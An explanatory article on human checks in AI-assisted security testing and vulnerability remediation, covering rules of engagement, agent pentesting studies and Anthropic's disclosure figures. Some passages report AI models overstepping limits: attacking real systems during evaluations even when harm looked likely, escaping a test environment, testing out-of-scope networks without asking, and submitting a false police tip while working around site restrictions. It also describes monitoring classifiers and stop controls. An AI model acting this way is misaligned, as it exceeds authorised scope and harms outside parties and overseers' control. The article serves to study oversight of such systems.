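# Human review and assurance in automated security testing and remediation

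## What are the steps from a security test to a deployed fix?

Security testing is the search for weaknesses in software and computer systems that an attacker could use. Remediation means removing those weaknesses, or making them harmless if they cannot be removed. Together they form a remediation pipeline, the steps from a suspected security flaw to a deployed fix. Until recently, people did most of this work with the help of tools. AI models can now search code for flaws, write up what they find and draft repairs, so it matters which of the older human checks still happen and what each was for.

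The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, documented the older process in two guides. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) explains how to plan, run and report a security test. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) explains how an organisation installs fixes on its machines. Together, they describe four stages: scoping, testing, reporting and fixing.

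### Basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets somebody break a system's security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require that someone be able to use the weakness to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, or to violate its security policy, so a bug with no security impact does not count. Scarfone and colleagues describe a common case, a web application that copies a visitor's input into a database query. If the visitor enters database commands instead of a name, the database may run them. Security staff call this SQL injection because the commands are written in SQL.

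An exploit is a program, script or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an input or script that demonstrates a vulnerability by triggering it.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws. Each CVE identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, so vendors, researchers and customers can be sure they are discussing the same one. Organisations authorised by the programme, often the vendors themselves, assign the identifiers. A flaw can have an identifier even when no fix exists.

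The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. In its current versions, scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of NIST's National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database's scores reflect only the innate characteristics of a flaw, not whether attackers are using it or what the affected machine does for its owner. A critical flaw on a forgotten test server may therefore matter less than a medium one on a payroll system. When a vendor publishes no details about a flaw, the database's staff assume the worst and assign a 10.0.

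Testers look for vulnerabilities in several ways. In a penetration test, people imitate attackers, often by carrying out real attacks on live systems, and usually combine several weaknesses to get further than any one would allow. A code scanner flags source code that matches patterns of known mistakes, without running the program. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of malformed or random inputs and watching for crashes. In an AI code audit, a language model searches the source code for flaws an attacker could exploit, and in many set-ups also runs the program to check whether a suspected flaw is real.

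Penetration testing takes so much skilled labour, and puts live systems at such risk, that Scarfone and colleagues thought once a year might be enough, with cheaper scans in between. An automated scan covers more of a network but shows only that a vulnerability may exist, whereas a successful attack confirms that it does.

### Scoping

From the outside, an authorised test can look exactly like an attack, so the testers and the organisation's security staff first write a document called the rules of engagement. It lists the systems the testers may touch and those they must avoid, such as a payroll database. It also sets out the permitted techniques, the hours of work, how to handle any data collected and whom to call if something breaks. If part of the network belongs to another company, that company usually has to consent in writing as well. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that lawyers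 always take part when a test is intrusive.

The sign-off at this stage is written authorisation. At a minimum, the test team leader and the organisation's senior management sign the rules to confirm that they understand the scope and boundaries. The testers need further permission only to go beyond those boundaries, normally in writing, from whoever signed or is in command. If they cause an incident or come across a real intruder, the guide advises them to stop until someone has dealt with it and cleared them to resume. All of this depends on the testers having read the rules and noticing when they are about to break them.

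### Testing

Human testers gather information about the target, such as its addresses, open services and software versions, and compare it with databases of known vulnerabilities. They then try to exploit the most likely weaknesses, use any access they gain to look further into the target, and repeat the process. Scarfone and colleagues want a record of every test, with its time, tool and commands. The record helps the organisation distinguish its testers from a real attacker and protects the testers if someone blames them for an outage.

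A security test first produces candidate findings, which are suspected flaws that nobody has yet confirmed. Many findings from automated scans are false positives, meaning that the reported vulnerability does not exist. At this stage, testers sign off on each finding after checking it themselves, either by examining the affected system by hand or by running a second tool and comparing the results. Examination by hand is slower but typically more accurate. The guide points out that a second tool often produces the same false positives as the first, so agreement between them may prove little.

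Testers also look for causes. A dozen machines may be outdated because of one faulty patching routine, and repairing the routine does more good than updating the machines one at a time. Triage means reproducing a candidate finding, deciding whether it is real and new, and rating its severity.

### Reporting

A test team that works for a system's owner gives the owner a report of the vulnerabilities it found, with recommended remedies. The owner then has to accept the report, which means taking responsibility for deciding what to do about each finding. Souppaya and Scarfone list four possible responses: the owner can accept the risk, mitigate it (for example, by patching the software or switching off the vulnerable feature), transfer part of it to someone else such as an insurer, or avoid it by removing the software. The decisions go into a plan that lists tasks, resources and dates. Scarfone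 and colleagues say at least the program manager or system owner should approve the planned actions before anyone carries them out.

Matters are harder when the finder and the owner are strangers, as when an outside researcher finds a flaw in a product that thousands of organisations run. Publishing at once would inform attackers before anybody had a fix, while silence would leave users exposed without knowing it. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, a handbook from the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated such cases since 1988, describes a process of gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties concerned, and then disclosing the flaw and its remedies to the public. CERT/CC distinguishes five roles:

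- the finder, who identifies the vulnerability;
- the reporter, who notifies the vendor;
- the vendor, who created or maintains the product;
- the deployer, who has to install the patch or take some other action;
- the coordinator, who helps the others to work together.

Disclosure policies commonly provide for an embargo, a period in which the vendor works on a fix and nobody publicizes the vulnerability. The CVE Program lists the embargo among the usual elements of such a policy but imposes no policy of its own. In CERT/CC's sequence, deployment comes after public disclosure, so deployers have to install the fix when attackers can already read about the vulnerability. Souppaya and Scarfone note that risk usually rises once a vulnerability is public, because attackers become more likely to write exploits for it.

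### Fixing

Two organisations often share this stage: the vendor or software project that changes the code, and the deployer that installs the result.

On the vendor's side, one developer writes the change and a second reads it, a step called code review. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes into the project, then approves it. The reviewer checks whether the change removes the flaw, whether it breaks anything else, and whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in the program. In the SQL injection case, a reviewer might notice that the fix blocks only the malicious string in the report and leaves the query open to any other.

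The deployer signs off on a fix through change approval. Souppaya and Scarfone write that, in preparation, staff decide how urgent the patch is, schedule it alongside the organisation's other changes, check that it is authentic and unaltered, and may test it before it reaches working systems. In the older guide, planned changes also go before a configuration control board, a committee that rules on changes to working systems. Scarfone and colleagues expected that administrators who learn of a weakness during a test may want to fix it immediately and have the testers check again. They call this admirable but ask testers to stress the normal change procedure.

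Caution makes sense because installing a patch can change existing security settings and create a new vulnerability while fixing the old one, or disrupt operations so badly that staff have to remove it. Testing first lowers that risk, but it takes staff time, gives attackers longer to act, and can still miss problems. Souppaya and Scarfone still argue for patching early, because an organisation has much more control over disruption from its own patching than over disruption from an intruder.

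They also think it is not feasible to assess the risk of every new vulnerability separately. They advise organisations to decide in advance how to handle routine patches, emergencies and machines that cannot be patched, and to rely on automation to keep up. Following this advice moves some of the human judgement from individual patches to rules that cover a class of patches. The recommendation dates from 2022 and is not about AI-written fixes.

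The last sign-off is the retest. Scarfone and colleagues note that a test team can verify a fix only by repeating the original test exactly. If the original attack now fails, a variation on it might still work. Even a good fix needs monitoring afterwards, because a user may uninstall the patch or restore an old version from a backup.

### Why different people do different jobs

The traditional process deliberately divides the work among different people. Scarfone and colleagues warn of a conflict of interest when the same person conducts a formal assessment and has to deal with its findings. NIST's catalogues of security controls call the general principle separation of duties. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces one version, which aims to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". A parallel requirement in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*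 gives programming, quality assurance and testing, and configuration management as examples of functions for different people to perform. Under such a division, a dishonest programmer needs an accomplice to ship a harmful change, though two people who conspire can still get past the control.

Honest error is a second reason to divide the work, and probably the more important one from day to day. An author checks a change using the same understanding of the program that produced it. If a developer wrongly believes that a function only receives short strings, that belief shapes both the code and the tests the developer thinks of writing, so the code passes. A colleague who does not share the belief may ask what happens with a long string. For the same reason, calling a review independent is not very informative unless readers know whom the reviewer is independent of. A second checker who tends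 to make the author's mistakes adds little, which is also the problem with comparing two similar scanners.

### Review, approval and assurance

Review, approval and assurance are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. In a review, someone looks at the work. An approval is a decision by an authorised party that is required before the next step can happen. Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, together with the evidence for it. This definition follows the NIST glossary, which ties assurance to specific claims and to methods that generate credible evidence for them.

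Any of the three can occur without the others. A colleague may read a patch and spot a mistake but have no power to stop it. A manager may approve a long list of changes without reading any of them. Scarfone and colleagues describe a case that falls short of assurance, in which an organisation, instead of retesting, asks the staff responsible for the repairs to sign a document listing what they did. They grant that this costs less in the short term but warn that leaving the changes without a technical check is risky. An auditor can learn from the signature whom to hold responsible, but very little about whether the flaw is gone.

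How much assurance evidence gives depends on how broad the claim is. A clean retest supports the narrow claim that a particular attack fails on a particular system. It gives much less support to the broader claim in NIST's glossary entry *System Assurance*, that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether introduced deliberately or by accident.

The traditional checks suit a human pace, where an occasional test produces a report that a few people can read and act on. Tools that test continuously and produce far more findings strain each stage at a different point.

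| Stage | Traditional human check | What automation puts under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The test leader and senior management sign the rules of engagement | The signatories' ability to foresee what the tester will do |
| Testing | Testers confirm candidate findings, by hand where they can | The time available for each finding |
| Reporting | The owner accepts the report and decides on each finding | The capacity of owners and maintainers to read and answer reports |
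| Fixing | A second developer reviews the code, the deployer approves the change, and testers repeat the original test | Reviewers' attention, the separation of author from checker, and the time for testing before release |

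## How does automation change the scope and conduct of a test?

Rules of engagement work best when the people signing them can roughly foresee what the tester will do. With conventional tools they mostly can, because a scanner runs a fixed set of checks against addresses somebody typed in, and a trained operator decides what to do with the output. An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, runs it through software tools and uses the result to choose the next one. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that such agents are unpredictable in three ways: their actions vary, their possible effects are open-ended, and people with little training can operate them. Older tools had some of these properties separately. A fuzzer's findings are hard to predict, for example, but it only produces a list of them. The paper raises concerns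 about the combination, because tight limits in one respect used to make up for loose ones in another.

### From written rules to technical limits

A human tester reads the rules of engagement and keeps them in mind, but software needs each rule in a form that a program can check before an action runs. The first mandatory requirement in the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, an early draft from the security non-profit OWASP, covers specifying and validating these rules. The usual rules translate roughly as follows.

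| Rule of engagement | Technical limit | What the limit cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | An allow-list of addresses and domains, plus network filters that block all other traffic | Whether a listed system still belongs to the client |
| Permitted methods | Blocked commands, and login credentials with narrow rights | Whether a permitted action would do damage on this machine |
| Hours and intensity | A schedule and a cap on the rate of requests | Whether a slow system is about to fail |
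| Stop conditions | Preset thresholds and a stop control | Whether something odd amounts to an incident |
| Contacts | Automatic alerts to a named person | Whether that person understands the alert and acts in time |
| Record of the test | A log of every action | Who reads it, and when |

OWASP's next two requirements concern address ranges and domain names, which need care in an allow-list. Different organisations use the same private address ranges inside their networks, so an address such as 10.0.0.5 identifies a machine only if the network is also specified. An entry that covers every subdomain of a company's website may include a shop or help desk that another firm hosts.

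Methods are harder to list. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls for rate limits, filters on outgoing traffic, and a blocklist that an agent cannot bypass, covering commands that delete files or database tables. But a blocklist catches only the forms of a command that its writers thought of, and an agent might delete the same records through an application's administration page. Narrow credentials are more reliable because an account without permission to delete cannot do so by either route. This protection can fail if the agent gains access to a more powerful account, which is often the aim of the test.

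OWASP's *Implementation Guide* describes a stop control with two phases. For the first five seconds, the platform starts nothing new but lets requests already under way finish. A forced phase follows, limited to 60 seconds. The guide also recommends keeping rate limits and risk thresholds in a configuration file, logging changes to it, and validating it with software, because an invalid file could break the safety system during a test.

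It matters a great deal whether a scope limit is written in the agent's instructions or enforced by the network around it. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 participants in 20 pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing, and gave each person eight hours to attack an identical, isolated network with the same authorised scope. One member of each pair, chosen at random, could use the coding agent Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. All the assisted testers told the agent the scope at the start, but 15 of the 20 still went outside it at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 unassisted testers. The assisted group made 505 out-of-scope attempts, 87% of them by four people, and the unassisted group made 8.

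The logs show how an agent could test networks outside the authorised scope even with a person in charge. One tester asked the agent to check its connection to two authorised subnets, which are blocks of network addresses. The agent found another subnet and tested that too, without asking. In a different run, the agent listed an out-of-scope network among its suggestions and the tester picked it. The agent treated the choice as permission and continued even after identifying the network as missing from the original scope. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the boundary outside the model, by checking each action against the authorised targets and sending traffic through a gateway that blocks access to any others.

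### Judgements that are hard to encode

An allow-list depends on someone knowing who owns each system. A human tester who sees an unfamiliar company's name on a login page can stop and call the client. Incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that no one should count on a model to do the same.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search later brought the total to four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner.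 In one of them, SecurityWeek reports, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, raised the possibility of an unrelated third party in 1%, and never questioned whether it had authorisation.

That could be explained by bad information, since the model had good reason to believe its instructions. Anthropic tested this by editing one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real-world harm was now more likely, but attacked anyway. Anthropic notes that its models always kept to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but staying on task does not protect the owner of a machine that the task wrongly targets. A working network filter would have blocked the traffic regardless of what the model believed.

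Whether an action is destructive also depends on the target. Happe and colleagues give the example of a power plant, where an ordinary vulnerability scanner could have catastrophic effects on fragile equipment. The same scan is routine in an office, so a list of forbidden commands is not enough, and somebody has to know what the target machine does.

### How agents compare with professional testers

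*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic comparison, which took place on the live computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and compared up to ten hours of their work with the first ten hours of work by AI agents on the same networks. They ran six existing agents and a new one of their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to several sub-agents at once and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version of ARTEMIS ran entirely on GPT-5, and the other used a mix of supervising models, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

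The mixed version submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid, and came second in the overall ranking, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version also submitted 11, but only 6 were valid. The professionals submitted 71 in total, of which 69 were valid. The existing agents mostly did worse than the professionals, and three found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

ARTEMIS and the professionals made different errors. ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. It also missed a flaw, reached through a graphical interface, that let an attacker run commands on a Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals found it. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers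 would not load its page.

The second-place result depends partly on the scoring. Each finding's score was its technical complexity plus a severity weight, from 1 for informational findings to 8 for critical ones. For an exploited flaw, complexity was the difficulty of detection plus the difficulty of exploitation. If the tester had only confirmed the flaw, the formula subtracted a fifth of the exploitation points instead of adding them all. One professional with 13 valid findings and the highest severity total came fourth because the flaws were technically simpler, though a client might well have preferred that report.

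Lin and colleagues' abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version had 6 valid findings. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, only $1 less than the professional. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only payments for using the models, not the cost of the people who watched them.

A member of the research team followed each agent's actions live, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. They worked from written definitions of out-of-scope and unsafe activity. Contact with any system not on the approved list, including those of outside vendors and cloud providers, was out of scope. Unsafe activity included locking accounts, corrupting data and causing outages. The monitors could kill the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection. They saw nothing out of scope or unsafe.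 The IT staff also knew about the test and approved some flagged actions that the university's defences would normally have blocked, so the study provides little evidence of how agents would fare against active defenders. The samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

The models in that study are now old. Happe and colleagues report that one research agent's success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with the generation of models released around November 2025. The experiment by Yu and colleagues used a newer model and more people, though it mainly compared testers with and without AI help. Assisted testers averaged 15.3 accepted findings, compared with 5.6 for unassisted testers, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen assisted testers found flaws on the internal network, behind the outward-facing machines, compared with three unassisted testers, although an unassisted tester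 had the highest individual score.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent by itself for the same length of time. It produced 22 valid findings, more than the average assisted tester, and would have rated highly on that number alone. But none of the findings were on the internal network, because the agent kept working on one outer application when a person might have moved on. It also made 73 out-of-scope attempts. ARTEMIS had no recorded out-of-scope attempts, perhaps because of the live monitoring, but the models and networks also differed, and neither study can separate these explanations.

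Experts also had more candidate findings to check from the assisted testers (411) than from the unassisted testers (139). They rejected about a quarter of the assisted testers' findings, and the published averages imply that they rejected about a fifth of the unassisted testers' findings. Some rejected findings were unsupported, while others restated a result already counted.

### Testing once a year and testing all the time

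Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, according to Lin and colleagues, and they describe the system as it was at that time. Continuous automated testing can check a change soon after it goes live, which is an advantage for software that changes daily, but frequent tests can still miss vulnerabilities. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) evaluated several agent set-ups three times on each target, and all missed many vulnerabilities. Pooling the runs affected the set-ups differently, and some accumulated so many false positives that repeated testing might be impractical.

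Continuous testing is not necessarily cheaper than a yearly test. At $18.21 an hour, running the cheaper version of ARTEMIS around the clock would cost about $160,000 a year. Two 40-hour weeks of a professional's time at $60 an hour cost $4,800 in wages, although a testing firm would charge its client more. An organisation that switches pays for far more hours of testing, and it should consider whether the extra findings justify the money and the time staff spend on the results.

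Authorisation can also go out of date. A yearly test usually begins with a review of the scope. The *Penetration Testing Standard Template* from Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority requires an approved plan with start and end dates. A continuous service has no natural end date, and while it runs the client may sell a business or give up a cloud address that then passes to someone else. It would be sensible for allow-list entries to expire unless someone renews them.

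Automation also makes it harder to say who is answerable for each action. The log of a conventional test links a command to the person who ran it, but when an agent runs the test, nobody may have chosen the particular command. Happe and colleagues describe responsibility as spread among the user, the maker of the tool and the maker of the underlying model, and note that even interactive tools hide long chains of steps from the person who delegated the task. The Cloud Security Alliance says the service contract and insurance policies must explicitly cover liability for the AI's autonomous actions. This settles who pays, but the client still needs to name an employee who can halt the test and has the time to watch it.

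### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions. The best-known case is directly relevant to how to limit a penetration test, although it was not one itself.

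Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

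An allow-list in the usual sense isn't possible when live pages are selected at random, because nobody has asked the owners for permission. An ordinary network filter would also have let the tip through, since a public form accepts submissions from anyone. The setup lacked a limit on what the model could do once it reached a page. Software could have let it read pages while blocking submissions, or sent it to copies of websites. Anthropic took the blunter step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. It also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

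The case also shows the limits of reviewing logs afterwards. Anthropic could use a log to trace the tip and notify the police, but the log could not undo a submission that someone might already have acted on. The harm was contained because the tip was marked as spam on the recipient's side. The cybersecurity incidents had raised a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic went back through 141,006 evaluation runs only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and breached another company. Complete logs are of limited use as an alarm if it takes news from a competitor to prompt a search.

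A check that runs before an action can prevent it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which looks for models aggressively probing or escaping a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This suits the cybersecurity incidents well, but it might not have caught the police tip, because web access was part of that task and filling in a form does not look like an escape.

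### Decisions that stay with people

Current guidance generally recommends that people authorise a test and set its boundaries. The vendor dxsense has reason to stress how much its software can do, but its page *Autonomous Penetration Testing* still leaves people to define the scope, approve destructive actions and receive the report.

There is less agreement about what happens in between. The Cloud Security Alliance says a testing system must not be fully autonomous and wants mandatory human approval for ambiguous or high-risk steps. OWASP's draft standard, *APTS*, allows four levels of autonomy, from assisted to fully autonomous, and adds requirements as the risk increases. Its lowest tier has 72 requirements, meant to ensure that a platform stays in scope, stops immediately on command and keeps an audit trail. The full set of 173 is for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous operation.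 No organization certifies compliance, and vendors may assess themselves.

CREST, an industry body that accredits testing firms, goes further by adding independent assessment. Its optional module for AI-enabled penetration testing requires the use of AI to be controlled, authorised and professionally supervised. Ten companies were in the first group to pass, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*.

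An approval step depends on how well the approver understands what is happening. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the assisted testers intervened 1,131 times, while the agents and their tools produced 106,593 log records. Fewer than a fifth of the interventions were approvals of a proposed action. Nobody can check every step at that volume, so it makes sense to reserve approvals for actions that are hard to undo and rely on technical limits for the rest. Happe and colleagues add that approval prompts protect only against honest mistakes, because a malicious operator will approve the attack.

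Automated testing of production systems, which real users depend on, seems more cautious in practice than the marketing suggests. In a survey by CREST, 47% of organisations used AI for reporting and 44% for scanning, but only 9% used autonomous agents for testing. Providers told CREST that they still rely heavily on human experts for the riskier stages. Yu and colleagues found similar caution among 167 people with penetration-testing experience, almost all apparently in mainland China. 85% would keep a human involved even if AI could do all the technical work, most often to control risk and keep the test within safe boundaries. One participant said their team had slowed down full automation because the models were too aggressive and hard to control on long tasks, especially where an interruption would hurt the business.

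## Who checks the findings before they are reported?

When a model produces thousands of candidate findings a month, it is hard to confirm each one before reporting it. If nobody checks them first, the maintainers of the affected software have to. *Handling Your First GHSA*, from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that makes grants for open-source security, describes the people who triage reports and write fixes as mostly unpaid volunteers.

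Anthropic's open-source disclosure programme is a useful case because the company publishes detailed figures. It is part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos models. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can also use the models on their own products, but Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot measure that work because the companies patch quietly.

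### Two routes to the maintainer

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before triage. A finding can then reach a maintainer by two routes.

On the slower route, Anthropic passes the candidate to one of six outside security firms, which triages it and, if the bug is real, writes a report for the maintainer. The firms did not produce the findings, but Anthropic engages them and gives priority to critical and high-severity findings. On the faster route, Anthropic reports the finding directly, without that independent check. The figures on 2 November 2026 were as follows.

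| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed findings |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 36.6% of reports |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | 63.4% of reports |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

Outside firms had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, and about 63% of the 5,087 reports had gone out without their review. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after their review. Some of those were probably known already, but Anthropic says it is holding back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. More reviewers would not clear the queue unless someone also had time to write to maintainers and answer their questions.

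The backlog is growing quickly. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. By 2 November, there were nearly 9,000 more candidates but fewer than 400 more reviews. The comparison is rough because the October figures are rounded.

Direct reporting was common well before October. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted 467 validated reports in June 2026 and 1,129 that Anthropic had sent without validation because maintainers asked for them. The unvalidated reports made up 71% of the total, a higher share than in November. He estimated that at the pace of the first 60 days, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the 23,019 candidates it had at the time.

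### What the 94.2% figure covers

The true positive rate among the reviewed findings may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic did not select findings for review at random but favoured those that looked most serious. The rate therefore cannot be applied to all the findings to conclude that Claude has found about 35,800 real vulnerabilities. The unreviewed findings may include more suspected vulnerabilities that Claude identified by reading code and never demonstrated, which seem easier to get wrong than a reproducible crash.

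The kind of software matters too. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer of the internet company Cloudflare, told CyberScoop that AI tools are far more likely to raise false alarms in languages such as C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. He also complained of reports full of speculation about whether anyone could exploit a bug, which leaves a person to find out. Unreviewed findings with a different mix of languages and evidence could therefore have a quite different error rate, possibly even a lower one, but we can't tell from the 94.2% figure.

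The candidate total also contains repeats, because Claude can find the same bug more than once. Anthropic has had to correct its published totals for this reason. Even if every unreviewed candidate described a real flaw, there would be fewer separate flaws than candidates.

The rate also uses a generous definition of success. It includes real bugs that had already been reported and "won't fix" cases, in which the bug exists but the maintainer is unlikely to repair it, for example because the affected code is almost impossible to reach. Anthropic counts these because the outside firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report, so nobody knows yet what the maintainer will decide. This is a fair way to measure whether the model describes real behaviour in the code, but a maintainer wants to know how many reports are new and worth acting on, and the published total of 6,009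 does not list those separately.

Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may wrongly confirm or reject a finding, and calls the number of true positives only one proxy for impact. It considers the number of patches more reliable, though patches take a long time to appear.

### OSS Scanner and reports without human review

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically searches a project's code and sends the results straight to its maintainers. The reports are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage", according to the announcement quoted in *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026). The service is based on the model of OSS-Fuzz, which Google runs for open-source projects, but uses language models instead of fuzzers.

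According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, projects receive the reports only if their core maintainers sign up by submitting a change to a public list, and Anthropic favours established projects that much other software depends on. Anthropic acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and intends the service for those that can keep up with verified reports of high- and critical-severity flaws. Projects that haven't joined can still receive reports that have been through the older review.

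Before the launch, Anthropic checked a sample of 97 findings. It judged that 85 (88%) met the bar for its disclosure programme, 11 were real but already known or duplicates, and one was false. Anthropic also cites improvements in models. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, language models went from finding under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. That result measures how many flaws the models miss, but a model that finds nearly every known flaw can still raise many false alarms. The sample of 97 is better evidence about false alarms, though it is small and Anthropic set the bar itself.

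Maintainers who had received unreviewed reports complained to Anthropic about inflated severity ratings and findings that did not account for their threat models. A threat model sets out which attackers and inputs a program is supposed to withstand. For example, a program may trust its configuration file because anyone able to edit the file already controls the machine. Without that information, an AI model could report a crash caused by a malicious configuration file as a serious flaw. An outside reviewer might well confirm the crash, but the maintainer would have little reason to treat it as a vulnerability.

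Cornelißen argues that OSS Scanner solves Anthropic's problem by moving triage to the maintainers, and that it helps them only if they have time for it. This seems right about where the work goes, but there is still a good case for the service. A flaw in Anthropic's queue stays open while other people with capable models search the same code, and maintainers can judge better than Anthropic whether they have time for more reports. That case depends on maintainers agreeing to receive untriaged findings. Anthropic says it sends these when maintainers request them, but describes this as something that "also happens", so it is unclear whether all 3,225 direct reports went to people who had asked.

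### VulnCheck's criticism

The harshest assessment of the programme is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which its researcher Patrick Garrity published on 9 November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Garrity compares the 37,966 candidates with 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". He adds that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates between early September and early November but recorded only 15 more fixes.

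The 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list in which the company commits to each finding before revealing the details. The 629 on the dashboard is the number of reported flaws for which a maintainer has since released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. Cornelißen treats the 217 as part of the 629.

Delay probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's policy, as Garrity quoted it in June, is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. A patched flaw may keep its old status in the ledger during that time. The counts in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) fit this explanation. They show 4,866 entries marked as reported and 217 as fixed, and the total of 5,083 nearly matches the 5,087 reports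 on the dashboard. The other 412 patched flaws are therefore most likely among the entries still marked as reported. VulnCheck has found 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, which also suggests that the ledger is incomplete.

Dividing by 37,966 is a bigger problem than the choice of 217. Maintainers cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about, and they had been told about at most 5,087. Of those reported flaws, 12% were patched. That is still low, and a lack of response from maintainers does not fully explain it, because they had responded to 3,635 of the reports.

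VulnCheck also highlights 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates, nearly eight times the number marked fixed. Anthropic uses this label for entries that describe the same bug as another of its own findings. It has a separate heading for bugs that outsiders had already reported. Garrity takes the duplicates as confirmation of his warning that other people would find and fix the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited, but they are not evidence that Anthropic was too slow.

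The duplicates are evidence of a different failure, and arguably a more relevant one. Spotting them is routine triage, but here it seems to have happened after the reports had reached maintainers. Anthropic says many of the duplicates were findings it had already reported, and that removing them lowered three of its totals between October and November, including the one for direct reports. According to Poireault, the company's October announcement put the number of unverified reports it had sent at nearly 5,000. The November dashboard shows 3,225. The drop is close to the number of entries newly marked as duplicates over the autumn, so roughly a third of the unverified reports appear to have repeated another one. However, Anthropic has not published that breakdown, and withdrawn findings account for part of the drop.

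The 94.2% rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts a repeat of a real bug as real. It can therefore rise even as duplicates and withdrawals increase, as it has since May, when it was 90.8%. Garrity finds this odd, but the duplicates don't undermine the rate in the way VulnCheck suggests. Some coverage overstated how much had been validated. Poireault described the 5,276 ledger entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as "validated as real unique vulnerabilities", although most of the reports among them had no outside review.

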